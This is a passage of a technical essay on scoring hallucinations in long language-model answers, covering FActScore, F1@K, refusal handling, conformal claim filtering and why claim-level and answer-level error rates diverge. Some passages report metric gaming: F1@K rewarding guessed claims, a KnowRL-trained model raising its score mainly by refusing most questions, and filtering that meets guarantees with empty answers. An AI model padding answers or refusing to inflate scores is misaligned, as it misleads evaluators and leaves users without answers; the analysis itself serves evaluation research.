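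Precision doesn't reflect how many facts an answer contains. In results published with the FActScore software, Alpaca 13B and Vicuna 13B had almost the same precision, 47.7% and 46.6%, but the average Alpaca biography contained 16.6 facts and the average Vicuna biography 50.9. The average Vicuna biography therefore had about 24 supported facts and 27 unsupported ones, compared with about 8 and 9 for Alpaca. A user might prefer Vicuna for collecting leads to check, but would probably prefer Alpaca for text they planned to publish.

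The software, which Min (2023) released, includes a length penalty that is not part of the definition in the paper. It multiplies the precision of an answer with $n$ facts by

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n > \gamma \\ e^{\,1-\gamma/n} & \text{if } n \leq \gamma \end{cases}$$

The default value of $\gamma$ is 10 facts, or about two sentences. An answer with nine facts keeps 89% of its score, one with five keeps 37%, and one with two keeps 2%. The penalty lowers the average precision of the four example answers from 93.5% to 77.7%, entirely because of answer A, which has no errors. Subtracting the penalised score from 100% would give an "error rate" of 22%.

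According to the software's instructions, the penalty usually doesn't change the ranking of systems unless one of them consistently writes very short answers. The program reports the score with and without the penalty, and setting $\gamma$ to 0 turns it off. The penalty depends on the number of facts, correct or not, so a system can avoid it by adding false statements. It also has no effect above ten facts, so it doesn't distinguish a short paragraph from a full biography.

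A milder correction is to divide the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. An answer with a single claim, if supported, then scores 0.5, and an answer with twenty supported claims and no others scores 0.95. Amatya and colleagues describe a training method that uses this score as part of its reward.

### F1@K

SAFE's developers chose a different approach, which many later evaluations have adopted. Their score, F1@K, combines precision with a simple measure of whether the answer contains enough correct information. If an answer has $T$ claims and evidence supports $S$ of them, then

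$$P = \frac{S}{T} \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

$K$ is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. If no claim is supported, the score is 0. Song and colleagues calculate the score for each answer and then average over the answers in each subject area.

With $K = 20$, answer A has a precision of 1 and a recall of 5/20, which gives a score of 0.40. Answer D has 21 correct claims and 4 wrong ones, so its precision is 0.84, its recall is 1 and its score is 0.91. The order of these two answers depends on the formula:

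| Formula | A: 5 correct, 0 wrong | D: 21 correct, 4 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Supported claims / (all claims + 1) | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Precision with length penalty | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| F1@20 | 0.40 | 0.91 |

B scores 0.67 and C scores 0.60, so B has the highest F1@20 even though it contains four of the five errors. That may be reasonable if the user wanted a detailed account. But F1@K measures overall quality and cannot be converted back into an error rate. An answer with 10 correct claims and 20 wrong ones scores 0.40, the same as the error-free answer A.

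F1@K can also reward guessing. When an answer has no more than $K$ supported claims, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{T+K}$$

Adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being correct is more than half the current score. At a score of 0.40, even a claim with a 21% chance of being correct raises the expected score. If A gained 15 claims that were each as likely to be wrong as right, its expected score would rise from 0.40 to about 0.63, but it would then contain seven or eight errors on average. Above $K$ supported claims, a new claim helps only if it is more likely to be correct than the average claim already in the answer. Training a system to maximise F1@K could therefore increase its answer-level error rate, especially if $K$ is high.

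### Choosing K

*HalluLens* (2025) reports scores on LongFact, the set of long-answer questions released with SAFE. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1@K of the models tested, at 95.0 out of 100 with $K = 64$ and 66.4 with $K = 178$. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5, so it presumably wrote much less.

Evaluators choose $K$ differently. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims extracted from all the models' answers in a subject area. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, which is lower and so gives higher scores for the same answers. *FactAlign* (2024) uses 100 and asks the models to include as many details and examples as possible. Amatya and colleagues use 20 for biographies and 19 for other factual requests, based on median claim counts from an earlier set of answers. They found that the choice of $K$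 affected scores more than any of the five training methods they compared.

A median also depends on which systems are compared. If an evaluator adds three very wordy models, $K$ rises and the concise models' scores fall, although their answers have not changed. Wan and colleagues add that $K$ comes from the same automatic extractor that the evaluation relies on. An extractor that splits sentences too finely will produce a higher $K$. They also point out that F1@K does not penalize answers that go far beyond $K$ with true but trivial statements.

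Their alternative, F1@K′, replaces $K$ with a separate number $K'$ for each answer, which human annotators provide. Recall then falls whether the number of supported claims is above or below $K'$:

$$R_{K'} = \frac{2}{1+e^{\gamma|S-K'|}}$$

Here $\gamma$ controls how quickly recall falls and is unrelated to the $\gamma$ in FActScore's penalty. The formula penalises an extractor that lists the same fact several times. But $K'$ is the number of claims that people found in that answer, not the number a good answer would contain. Answer A has five claims and all are correct, so $S$ and $K'$ are both 5 and it gets full marks. F1@K′ is therefore useful for testing extractors and judges but doesn't solve the problem of short answers.

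Averaging can also hide large differences between automatic scores and those based on human annotations. Using this formula, FaStfact gave an overall score of 0.780, close to the human-based score of 0.792. But its score was 0.155 too high on biographies and 0.115 too low on essays, advice and other open-ended answers, and these differences largely cancelled out. An evaluator who publishes only an overall average should at least check that the scores for separate subject areas agree with it.

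Any fixed $K$ also treats all facts as interchangeable. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) objects that a fixed $K$ doesn't identify which facts are missing. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead measures recall against a list of facts taken from documents found for the question, so it can detect when an answer omits an important fact.

### Refusals and answers without claims

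Suppose the system refuses a fifth question. The refusal contains no claims, so the pooled rate stays at 10%. The other rates depend on how the evaluator treats it:

| Score | Refusal left out | Refusal counts as error-free | Refusal counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-answer average | 6.5% | 5.2% | 25.2% |
| Answers with any error | 50% | 40% | 60% |

FActScore leaves out refusals, and its software also leaves out any answer from which it extracts no facts. It reports the share of prompts that the system answered separately. From the original human annotations, one can calculate what the scores would have been if refusals had counted as zero:

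| System | Prompts answered | FActScore | Refusals count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 42.5% | 42.3% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| PerplexityAI | 90.7% | 71.5% | 64.9% |

ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT falls from about 16 points to 8. Part of the original lead probably came from ChatGPT refusing to write about the people it had the least information about. Those refusals are useful, but they don't show that ChatGPT has more information than InstructGPT.

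The evaluator also has to recognise refusals, which isn't always easy. The FActScore software checks for them only if the user turns that option on. Its general-purpose detector treats an answer as a refusal if it begins with "I'm sorry" or contains the words "provide more" anywhere. It would miss a refusal such as "I have no information about this person" and wrongly discard a biography that says a mayor promised to "provide more housing".

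A score that leaves out refusals can rise simply because a system refuses more questions. Amatya and colleagues tested a model trained with KnowRL, a method that gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. On a set of short factual questions, the model's score rose from 2.0% to 5.7% after training. But the model refused most of the questions, so the increase came largely from excluding refusals from the score.

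Other evaluations give answers without claims the lowest score. F1@K is 0 for any answer with no supported claims, and Amatya and colleagues set precision to 0 for answers without claims. This prevents a system from raising its score by making no claims, but it gives a refusal the same score as an answer whose claims are all false. It is also unsuitable for prompts that don't call for facts, such as a request for a short story, because an answer without claims may be what the user wanted.

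Error rates are clearest when they exclude refusals and are published alongside the response rate. When comparing several systems, it also helps to calculate the rates only on questions that every system answered, because otherwise a system that refuses the hardest questions has an easier test.

### Combining confidence scores instead of verdicts

A developer who can't check every claim may want to estimate which answers are unreliable. Bouchard and colleagues tested methods that do this without outside evidence. In the simplest successful method, the model answers the same question ten more times, and a second model estimates how strongly each new answer implies each claim in the original. The average of these estimates is the claim's confidence score. A claim that appears in only one answer is more likely to be invented.

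To combine the claim scores into one score for the answer, Bouchard and colleagues tried a simple average, a geometric mean, an average weighted by rank, and the minimum, which uses only the least certain claim. They then measured how well each combined score correlated with the share of correct claims in the answer. The simple average worked best overall, although the geometric mean and the rank-weighted average did better in about a fifth of the combinations of model and scoring method. Using the minimum lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

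This result has limited relevance to answer-level error rates because the target was itself an average of claim verdicts, which favored averaging the confidence scores. If an answer has 24 certain claims and one doubtful claim, the minimum score will be low even though at least 24 of the 25 claims are probably correct. But the doubtful claim matters a lot to someone who wants to know whether the answer contains any error. Bouchard and colleagues didn't test that target, though they suggest the minimum may suit high-risk uses.

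They also used the scores to remove doubtful claims. Discarding the less certain half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%. At roughly 25 claims per answer, the average number of errors would fall from about seven to just over one, but many of the shortened biographies would still contain an error.

### Conformal factuality

To control the answer-level rate directly, a developer has to choose the cut-off for removing claims more carefully. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed a way to do this based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past examples to set limits on future errors. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, and the method removes claims until at least $1-\alpha$ of the answers should be free of errors. The procedure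 has five steps:

1. Collect $n$ questions with the system's answers, split the answers into claims, and label each claim as acceptable or wrong.
2. Give every claim a confidence score. One of the better methods had GPT-4 answer the question five more times and counted how many of those answers contained the claim.
3. For each answer, find the wrong claim with the highest confidence and record its score, $r_i$. Removing every claim with that score or lower would leave only correct claims. If the answer has no wrong claims, $r_i$ is the lowest possible score.
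4. Sort the $n$ values of $r_i$ from lowest to highest. The cut-off $q$ is the value in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. In each new answer, remove the claims with a confidence of $q$ or lower, and have a language model write the remaining claims as normal text.

Suppose a developer has nine labelled answers and accepts errors in 20% of answers. The nine recorded scores are 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The cut-off is the score in position $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, which is 0.70, so the system keeps only claims with a confidence above 0.70.

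The argument for why this works is short. A new answer also has a highest-scoring wrong claim, although nobody knows its score. If the new question is of the same kind as the nine old ones, this score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. In at least eight cases out of ten, it is no higher than the eighth of the original scores, so the cut-off removes it along with every other wrong claim. In general,

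$$1-\alpha \;\leq\; P(\text{no wrong claim remains}) \;\leq\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The smallest $\alpha$ that the method allows is $1/(n+1)$, so nine labelled answers can't support a target above 90%.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are inaccurate, but the method then removes more correct claims along with the wrong ones. The guarantee also holds if the errors in an answer depend on each other, because the argument is based on comparing whole answers.

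The guarantee does depend on other assumptions, most importantly that the labelled and new questions are exchangeable. This means that their order carries no information, as when both are random samples from the same source. A cut-off based on famous people would probably leave far more errors in biographies of obscure ones, since Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. The labels also have to be right, and "correct" means only what the labeller accepted, which for Mohri and Hashimoto included subjective statements but not unverifiable ones. The model that writes up the remaining claims must not add or drop any.

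Even when these assumptions hold, the guarantee is an average over questions and over possible sets of labelled examples. A system with an 80% target could be error-free in 95% of answers about science and 65% of answers about history. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 questions into 25 for setting the cut-off and 25 for testing. The average result was close to the target, but the standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points. Some of that variation comes from the small test sets, but a developer who sets the cut-off once from 25 answers could miss the target by a wide margin.

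### What the guarantee costs

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to biography requests, real Google search questions and mathematics problems. Only about a quarter of the original biographies were free of errors. The method raised this to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. For search questions and mathematics problems, about 75% of the original answers were correct. Raising this by roughly 15 points meant removing about a quarter of the claims in the search answers and a tenth of those in the mathematics answers.

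Most biographies lost about half of their claims, so the method wasn't simply deleting the difficult ones. A biography of the journalist Michael Valpy lost his date of birth and supposed award nominations but kept his newspaper career, books and teaching. One of Zamfir Arbore kept only his years of birth and death, where he came from and that he was a political activist. In a mathematics problem with three terms, the method removed the one term that GPT-4 had worked out incorrectly, leaving a correct but unfinished solution.

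Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a weaker guarantee that could let answers keep more content. It requires only that a chosen share of the remaining claims, such as 90%, be correct in most answers. They found that this brought little benefit.

In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) applied the method to systems that search for documents in several rounds, using what they find in one round to choose the next search, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. They based each claim's confidence score on how similar a retrieved document was to both the question and the claim. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini on 60 questions from each of three collections, using half of the questions to set the cut-off and half for testing, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

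Without filtering, between 56% and 76% of the answers were fully supported, depending on the model and collection. With a 95% target, the figure was 96% to 97% in all six combinations. But the method counts an empty answer as fully supported, since it contains no unsupported claim, and most of the answers were empty:

| Model | Questions | Answers with any content left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers with content |
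|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 22.0% | 8.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 31.9% | 14.9% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 51.4% | 28.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | HotpotQA | 10.8% | 5.2% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | Natural Questions | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | TriviaQA | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |

For GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, the official success rate was 96.4%, but a user would have received an answer to only about one question in ten. More than a quarter of those answers contained an unsupported claim. A 90% target left fewer answers empty, but the share was still between 22% and 68%.

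The similarity score is a more likely cause of this loss than the several rounds of searching, because a false claim can closely resemble a relevant document. When Llama 3.1 8B searched only once for the HotpotQA questions, the 95% target left content in 21.0% of its answers, almost the same as with several rounds. These results are less certain than those of Mohri and Hashimoto, who labelled the claims by hand, because here each model judged the claims in its own answers.

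Stricter filtering didn't always improve the claim-level rate either. As the target share of answers without an error rose from 80% to 95% for GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, the share of remaining claims that were supported fell from 87.1% to 82.1%. Only about three answers per test set had any content left at the stricter target, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the guarantee covers only the share of answers without an error, so a system can meet it by returning more empty answers even if its remaining claims become less accurate.

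## Why claim-level and answer-level rates diverge

An answer is free of errors only if every claim in it is correct, so the answer-level error rate depends on the claim-level error rate, the number of claims in each answer, and how the wrong claims are spread across answers.

### If errors were independent

Suppose each claim has a probability $p$ of being wrong, whatever happens with the other claims. One claim is correct with probability $1-p$, two claims are both correct with probability $(1-p)^2$, and all $n$ claims are correct with probability $(1-p)^n$. The share of answers with at least one error is then

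$$\text{answer-level rate} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

| Claim-level rate | 5 claims per answer | 20 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 92.3% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 87.8% | 99.5% |

For short, accurate answers, the answer-level rate is close to $n \times p$, where $n$ is the number of claims per answer and $p$ is the claim-level error rate. As answers get longer or less accurate, the answer-level rate rises more slowly than $n \times p$, because more of the wrong claims fall in answers that already contain one.

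The same thing happens on a smaller scale within a sentence. In the biographies that Bouchard and colleagues collected from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28% of claims were wrong, but 54% of sentences were. (Part of this gap may have another cause, because they left subjective statements out of the claims but not out of the sentences.)

Length can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a concise system writes five-claim answers and gets 6% of its claims wrong, while a detailed system writes twenty-claim answers and gets 3% wrong. The detailed system has half the claim-level error rate, but 46% of its answers contain an error, compared with 27% for the concise system. To match the concise system's answer-level rate, it would have to lower its claim-level rate to about 1.5%. However, its average answer contains about 19 correct claims and the concise system's fewer than five, so a reader who wants a full account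 might still prefer the detailed system.

The difference in answer length is enough to explain why the two legal systems in the first section change order between claim-level and answer-level rates. The formula gives an answer-level rate of 35% for the GPT-4 system and 23% for the Mixtral system, close to the 30.9% and 21.5% that Das and colleagues measured.

### What clustering does

Real errors aren't independent. Suppose 100 answers contain 20 claims each, and 5% of the claims, or 100 in total, are wrong. The answer-level error rate is 5% if those errors make up the whole of five answers, and 100% if every answer contains exactly one. If errors were independent, the expected rate would be 64%, and any clustering of errors in the same answers would lower it.

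As a less extreme example, suppose a system makes no mistakes on half of its topics and gets 10% of its claims wrong on the other half. Its claim-level rate is still 5%. With 20 claims per answer, 88% of the answers on the harder topics contain an error, so the answer-level rate across all topics is 44%.

This happens because $(1-p)^n$, the chance of an error-free answer, is convex in $p$, meaning its graph curves upwards. Lowering $p$ from 5% to 0% raises this chance from 36% to 100%, but raising $p$ from 5% to 10% lowers it only to 12%. The easy topics therefore gain more error-free answers than the hard topics lose.

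The beta-binomial model lets the error rate vary more gradually. It draws each answer's error rate from a beta distribution (which covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes) with an average of $p$. Each claim in that answer is wrong with that probability. Medical statisticians use the model for repeated yes/no results from the same patient, as in *Accounting for overdispersion and clustering in binomial data from N-of-1 trials* (2026). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends it for AI tests in which groups of results are related.

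The within-answer correlation $\rho$ describes how much the error rate varies between answers. It is 0 if all answers have the same error rate and 1 if every answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong. The answer-level rate is

$$1-\prod_{k=0}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{p\,(1-\rho)}{1-\rho+k\rho}\right)$$

The fraction is the chance that the next claim is wrong when the first $k$ claims were all correct. With $p = 5\%$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the first claim has a 5% chance of being wrong. If it is correct, the second has a 4% chance, and after 19 correct claims the twentieth has a chance of less than 1%. The chance falls because each correct claim makes it more likely that the answer has a low error rate. If the first claim is wrong, the second has a 24% chance of being wrong. The difference between 24% and 4% is 0.2, which is $\rho$.

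With a claim-level rate of 5% and 20 claims per answer, the model gives:

| $\rho$ | Answer-level rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 0.05 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even when errors cluster only weakly, an evaluator who estimates the answer-level rate from the claim-level rate and answer length alone could easily get a figure twice as high as the real one.

### How much real errors cluster

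Das and colleagues published how many answers had no wrong claims, one wrong claim, two, and so on, so we can test the independence formula. They gave the eight systems questions about Luxembourg's civil code as well as the GDPR questions. Five of the 16 results are below, with claim-level rates pooled from their counts.

| Questions and system | Claims per answer | Claim-level rate | Answer-level rate if independent | Measured answer-level rate |
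|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, neural search with GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.2% | 20% | 20.1% |
| GDPR, keyword search with GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.9% | 29% | 20.1% |
| GDPR, neural search with GPT-5 | 9.5 | 6.9% | 49% | 36.2% |
| GDPR, neural search with Llama 3 8B | 9.2 | 9.3% | 59% | 48.3% |
| Civil code, keyword search with Mixtral | 6.4 | 14.2% | 63% | 41.1% |

The measured rate was at or below the rate expected if errors were independent in all 16 cases, but the gap ranged from almost zero to more than 20 points. Some of the gap comes from differences in answer length, since a few long answers can contain many of the errors. In the last row, allowing for this lowers the expected rate from 63% to about 58%. A $\rho$ of roughly 0.25 would account for the rest of the gap.

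*Not Wrong, But Untrue*, a study of document tools, also suggests strong clustering. Gemini's ten answers contained about 16 hallucinations, which would have affected about 80% of the answers if they had fallen at random, but affected only 40%. Ten answers are too few to estimate $\rho$, though.

Errors don't always cluster in the same answers. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of 4,000 Arabic answers, has 2,419 marked errors. If these were scattered at random, about 45% of the answers would contain at least one, which is close to the observed 44.7%. Only 22.1% of the flawed answers contain more than one marked error. However, the annotators marked stretches of text rather than claims, so one long stretch could contain several wrong claims.

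### Hard topics and snowballing

Wrong claims cluster partly because some topics are harder than others. Min and colleagues found that precision was lower for obscure people, so wrong claims are concentrated in those people's biographies. Even with web search, PerplexityAI's precision fell by half between the best-known and the most obscure people.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how much error rates vary between answers from the same model. It covered open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and used Claude with web search to check their claims. If a typical answer from the largest model, Qwen3-32B, had 20% of its claims wrong, then on questions about many subjects, an answer one standard deviation worse would have about 45% wrong and an answer one standard deviation better about 7%. For biographies, the figures would be about 69% and 3%.

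Another possible cause is that one mistake leads to the next. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) called this "hallucination snowballing" in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes/no questions that were hard to answer immediately, such as whether 9677 is a prime number. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then justified it. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 isn't prime, and added that it equals 13 × 745. When the researchers asked about such false justifications in a new conversation, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The models could often tell that a justification was false, but had produced it anyway to fit their initial answer.

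These questions were designed to cause snowballing, since a wrong "no" requires a false factor to support it. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of the wrong answers. It is less clear how often snowballing happens in ordinary long answers, where many claims don't depend on each other.

Chakrabarti found a strong association between neighbouring claims in ordinary long answers. The last two columns include only answers with both supported and unsupported claims, to reduce the effect of topics on which a model gets everything right or everything wrong.

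| Model | Next claim wrong after a correct one | After a wrong one | Mixed answers: after a correct one | Mixed answers: after a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 95% | 74% | 80% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44% | 84% | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33% | 75% | 39% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 65% | 29% | 50% |

For the 8B model, the difference falls from 42 points to 21 in mixed answers, so topic difficulty seems to explain at least half of it. Chakrabarti attributes the rest to snowballing, but mixed answers can still differ a lot in difficulty, since one may have only one wrong claim and another only one correct claim.

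Streaks of right or wrong answers are hard to interpret for the same reason. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 small open models five questions about one topic in a single prompt. Accuracy on the next question rose from a baseline of 30% to 57% after four correct answers in a row and fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong answers, a pattern they describe as momentum.

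But half of the topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed ones. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right on popular topics and 20% on obscure ones, and its answers don't influence each other. After four correct answers, the topic is almost certainly a popular one, so there is about a 60% chance that the next answer is correct. After three wrong answers, the chance is 24%. Differences between topics could therefore produce most of this pattern without any snowballing.

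Experiments that change an answer partway through are better evidence. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies, made the first sentence false, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from there. Precision in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and across all the later sentences it rose from 90.8% to 91.2%. A wrong date of birth doesn't need further false claims to support it, which may be why the result differs so much from the one for prime numbers.

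Zhao and colleagues also found a correlation of only about 0.1 between neighbouring errors, and almost none between errors further apart. This is evidence against strong snowballing, but not against clustering, because their calculation compares each claim with the average for its own answer, which removes the differences between easy and hard topics. The $\rho$ in the beta-binomial model includes those differences, so it could be much higher than 0.1 for the same biographies.

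Chakrabarti's own experiment suggests the opposite. A larger model monitored a smaller one as it wrote and steered it away from word choices where the two models disagreed unusually strongly. This lowered the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. Steering only in the gap between a wrong claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the errors that would have followed immediately. Chakrabarti kept the average disagreement between the models constant so that the larger one wouldn't simply supply better facts. The method still relies on the larger model's preferences, though, and it may have prevented some errors unrelated to the earlier mistake.

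Topic difficulty seems a more likely explanation than snowballing for most error clustering in biographies and similar answers, though snowballing probably does occur when later claims have to justify an earlier one. If developers prevent only these follow-on errors, the claim-level rate falls but the answer-level rate doesn't, because each affected answer still contains its first mistake.

### Errors later in the text

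Many studies find more errors towards the end of an answer, and Min and colleagues found this for all the systems they tested. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) reports that in image captions written by the model LLaVA-1.5, 6.7% of first claims about objects mentioned something that wasn't in the picture, compared with 19.9% of fourth and later claims. In the test by Islam and colleagues, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth.

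Summaries can show the same decline even though the source text is available throughout. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) divided long summaries into five equal parts and scored how well the source supported each. For the longest Wikipedia texts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.76 in the first part and 0.61 in the last. GPT-4o mini and a Qwen model also did worst near the end, but Mistral 7B showed little consistent decline. Scores for human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and then recovered, so the late decline isn't simply a feature of summaries. Summarising the source in sections and merging the results removed most of the decline for Llama.

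*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), however, found no systematic rise in errors towards the end of answers. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that contradictions in long generated stories were most common 40% to 60% of the way through.

Zhao and colleagues tested why longer biographies are less accurate. GPT-4o's precision was 94.5% when they asked for 100 words and 90.5% when they asked for 500. The amount of preceding text had almost no effect on the precision of a 200-word section about a person's career, which stayed between 92% and 93%. The amount GPT-4o had to write about one topic did matter. Precision averaged 86.0% when it wrote 400 words about either a person's early life or their career, compared with 88.3% when it split the 400 words between the two. The model probably uses its most reliable facts first and then has to add less certain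 ones.

The relationship between the two rates hardly changes when later claims in an answer are more likely to be wrong than earlier ones. With twenty independent claims, the answer-level rate is 64.5% if the first ten each have a 2% chance of being wrong and the next ten an 8% chance, and 64.2% if all twenty have a 5% chance. Clustering depends on differences between answers, which have a much larger effect than differences within them.

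The number of claims affects the answer-level error rate more than the decline in precision does. Suppose GPT-4o's biographies contain ten claims per 100 words and the errors are independent. The 100-word version would have a 43% chance of containing at least one error. At the same claim-level error rate, the 500-word version would have a 94% chance, and its lower precision would raise this only to 99%.

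Qwen3-32B's error rate on questions about many subjects rose from 11% at the start of its answers to about 28% at the end, while Qwen3-0.6B's rose from 63% to about 72%. Chakrabarti argues that larger models are less reliable because their error rate rises more steeply over an answer, and the relative increase was indeed larger for Qwen3-32B (about 153%, compared with 14%). But Qwen3-32B was still far more accurate at the end of its answers than Qwen3-0.6B was at the beginning.

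### Why the two rates improve by different amounts

Suppose each answer contains 15 claims and a new version of the system lowers the claim-level rate from 10% to 6.7%, a reduction of 33%. If the errors are independent, the answer-level rate falls from 79% to 65%, a reduction of only 19%. The answer-level rate falls less because many answers had more than one error, and correcting one error in such an answer still leaves at least one other.

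The difference depends on the starting point. Each row below cuts the claim-level rate by about a third, again with 15 claims per answer:

| Claim-level rate | Answer-level rate | Reduction in answer-level rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 20% | 99.5% to 96.5% | 3% |
| 10% to 6.7% | 79% to 65% | 19% |
| 3% to 2% | 37% to 26% | 29% |
| 1% to 0.67% | 14% to 10% | 31% |

For small changes, there is a simple approximation. If $\lambda = np$ is the average number of errors per answer, then

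$$\frac{\text{percentage reduction in answer-level rate}}{\text{percentage reduction in claim-level rate}} \approx \frac{\lambda}{e^{\lambda}-1}$$

If errors are independent and answers stay the same length, a 1% relative cut in the claim-level error rate lowers the answer-level rate by about 0.95% when there is an average of one error in every ten answers, by 0.43% with 1.5 errors per answer, and by 0.16% with three. The answer-level rate was therefore of little use to the developers of early systems, which made many errors per answer.

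An announcement of a new model can therefore report two quite different improvements that are both correct. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, for example, reports that claims were 33% less likely to be false than with GPT-5.2 and that responses were 18% less likely to contain an error. These figures are close to those in the 10% to 6.7% example, but many other combinations of length, error rate and clustering would also produce them.

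With clustering, it also matters which errors disappear. Suppose a system writes 100 answers with 20 claims each. Ten answers are about topics it knows little about and contain ten wrong claims each, 40 answers contain one wrong claim each, and the other 50 are correct. The claim-level rate is 7% and the answer-level rate is 50%. Two possible improvements have very different effects:

| Change | Claim-level rate | Answer-level rate |
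|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 50% |
| Correct the ten worst answers | 2% | 40% |
| Correct the 40 single errors | 5% | 10% |

Correcting the worst answers lowers the claim-level error rate by 71% but the answer-level rate by only 20%. Correcting the answers that contain a single error lowers the two rates by 29% and 80%, respectively.

Recent progress seems closer to fixing the worst answers first, which leaves the remaining errors more scattered and makes the claim-level rate fall faster than the answer-level rate. *KGHaluBench* (2026) separates failures to recognise the subject of a question from errors in the details. The rate of failures to recognise the subject was 54.8% among models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and 11.9% among larger commercial models. Errors in the details were only about 25% lower in the larger models, and around 40% of those models' answers still contained a single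 wrong fact.

### Counting only major errors at one level

Some evaluations, such as the GPT-5 chart from OpenAI, count every wrong claim at the claim level but only major errors at the answer level. Suppose answers contain 20 claims, 5% of claims are wrong, and one in five of the wrong claims is a major error. If errors are independent, the rates are:

| | All errors | Major errors only |
|---|---|---|
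| Claims | 5% | 1% |
| Answers | 64% | 18% |

An evaluator who publishes 5% for claims and 18% for answers is counting all errors in the first figure but only major errors in the second. This makes the gap look much smaller than it would if both figures counted the same errors. If only one in 20 wrong claims were major, the answer-level figure would be 4.9%, almost the same as the claim-level rate, although 64% of the answers would still contain an error.

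Reporting a claim-level rate for all errors alongside an answer-level rate for major errors can also hide or exaggerate progress. If a new version removes only minor errors, the claim-level rate falls but the share of answers with a major error stays the same. Removing only major errors barely changes the claim-level rate, though the answer-level rate could fall to zero.

Das and colleagues' results include a real example, because they also counted contradicted claims separately from those the reference answer merely failed to support. For the system that combined neural search with GPT-5, 5.6% of claims on the GDPR questions were unsupported or contradicted, and 36.2% of answers contained at least one such claim. Only 5.3% of answers contained a contradicted claim, so someone who saw just the 5.6% and the 5.3% might conclude that errors were equally common at both levels. The 5.3% is somewhat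 doubtful, however. In 5 of the 16 combinations of system and question set, the published share of answers with a contradicted claim is higher than the share with an unsupported or contradicted claim, which should be impossible under the study's definitions.

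## Errors that no single claim contains

If every claim in an answer is correct, both error rates are zero. The answer can still mislead, because readers also draw conclusions from how the claims fit together, and they can't account for what the answer leaves out.

| Cause | Example | Why the claims pass |
|---|---|---|
| Two people merged into one | A biography of Dick Hanley gives a swimmer's year of birth and a football coach's year of death | Each date is right for one of the two men |
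| False order | "Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and then discovered radium" | She did both, but discovered radium in 1898 |
| False cause | "The Titanic sank because it was the largest ship in the world" | It sank, and it was the largest ship |
| Lost qualification | A parent asks how much paracetamol a child can take, and the answer gives a limit of 4 grams a day | Many pages give this limit, but it is for adults |
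| Omitted fact | A user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks about back pain, and the answer suggests ibuprofen, which relieves pain and needs no prescription | Both facts are true, but taking the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding |
| Conclusion that doesn't follow | "The train is faster and cheaper than the flight, so anyone in a hurry should fly" | The comparison is right, and many extractors drop advice |
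| Contradiction | One paragraph calls the Nile the world's longest river, and another says it is the Amazon | Sources disagree, so a search for each claim can find support |

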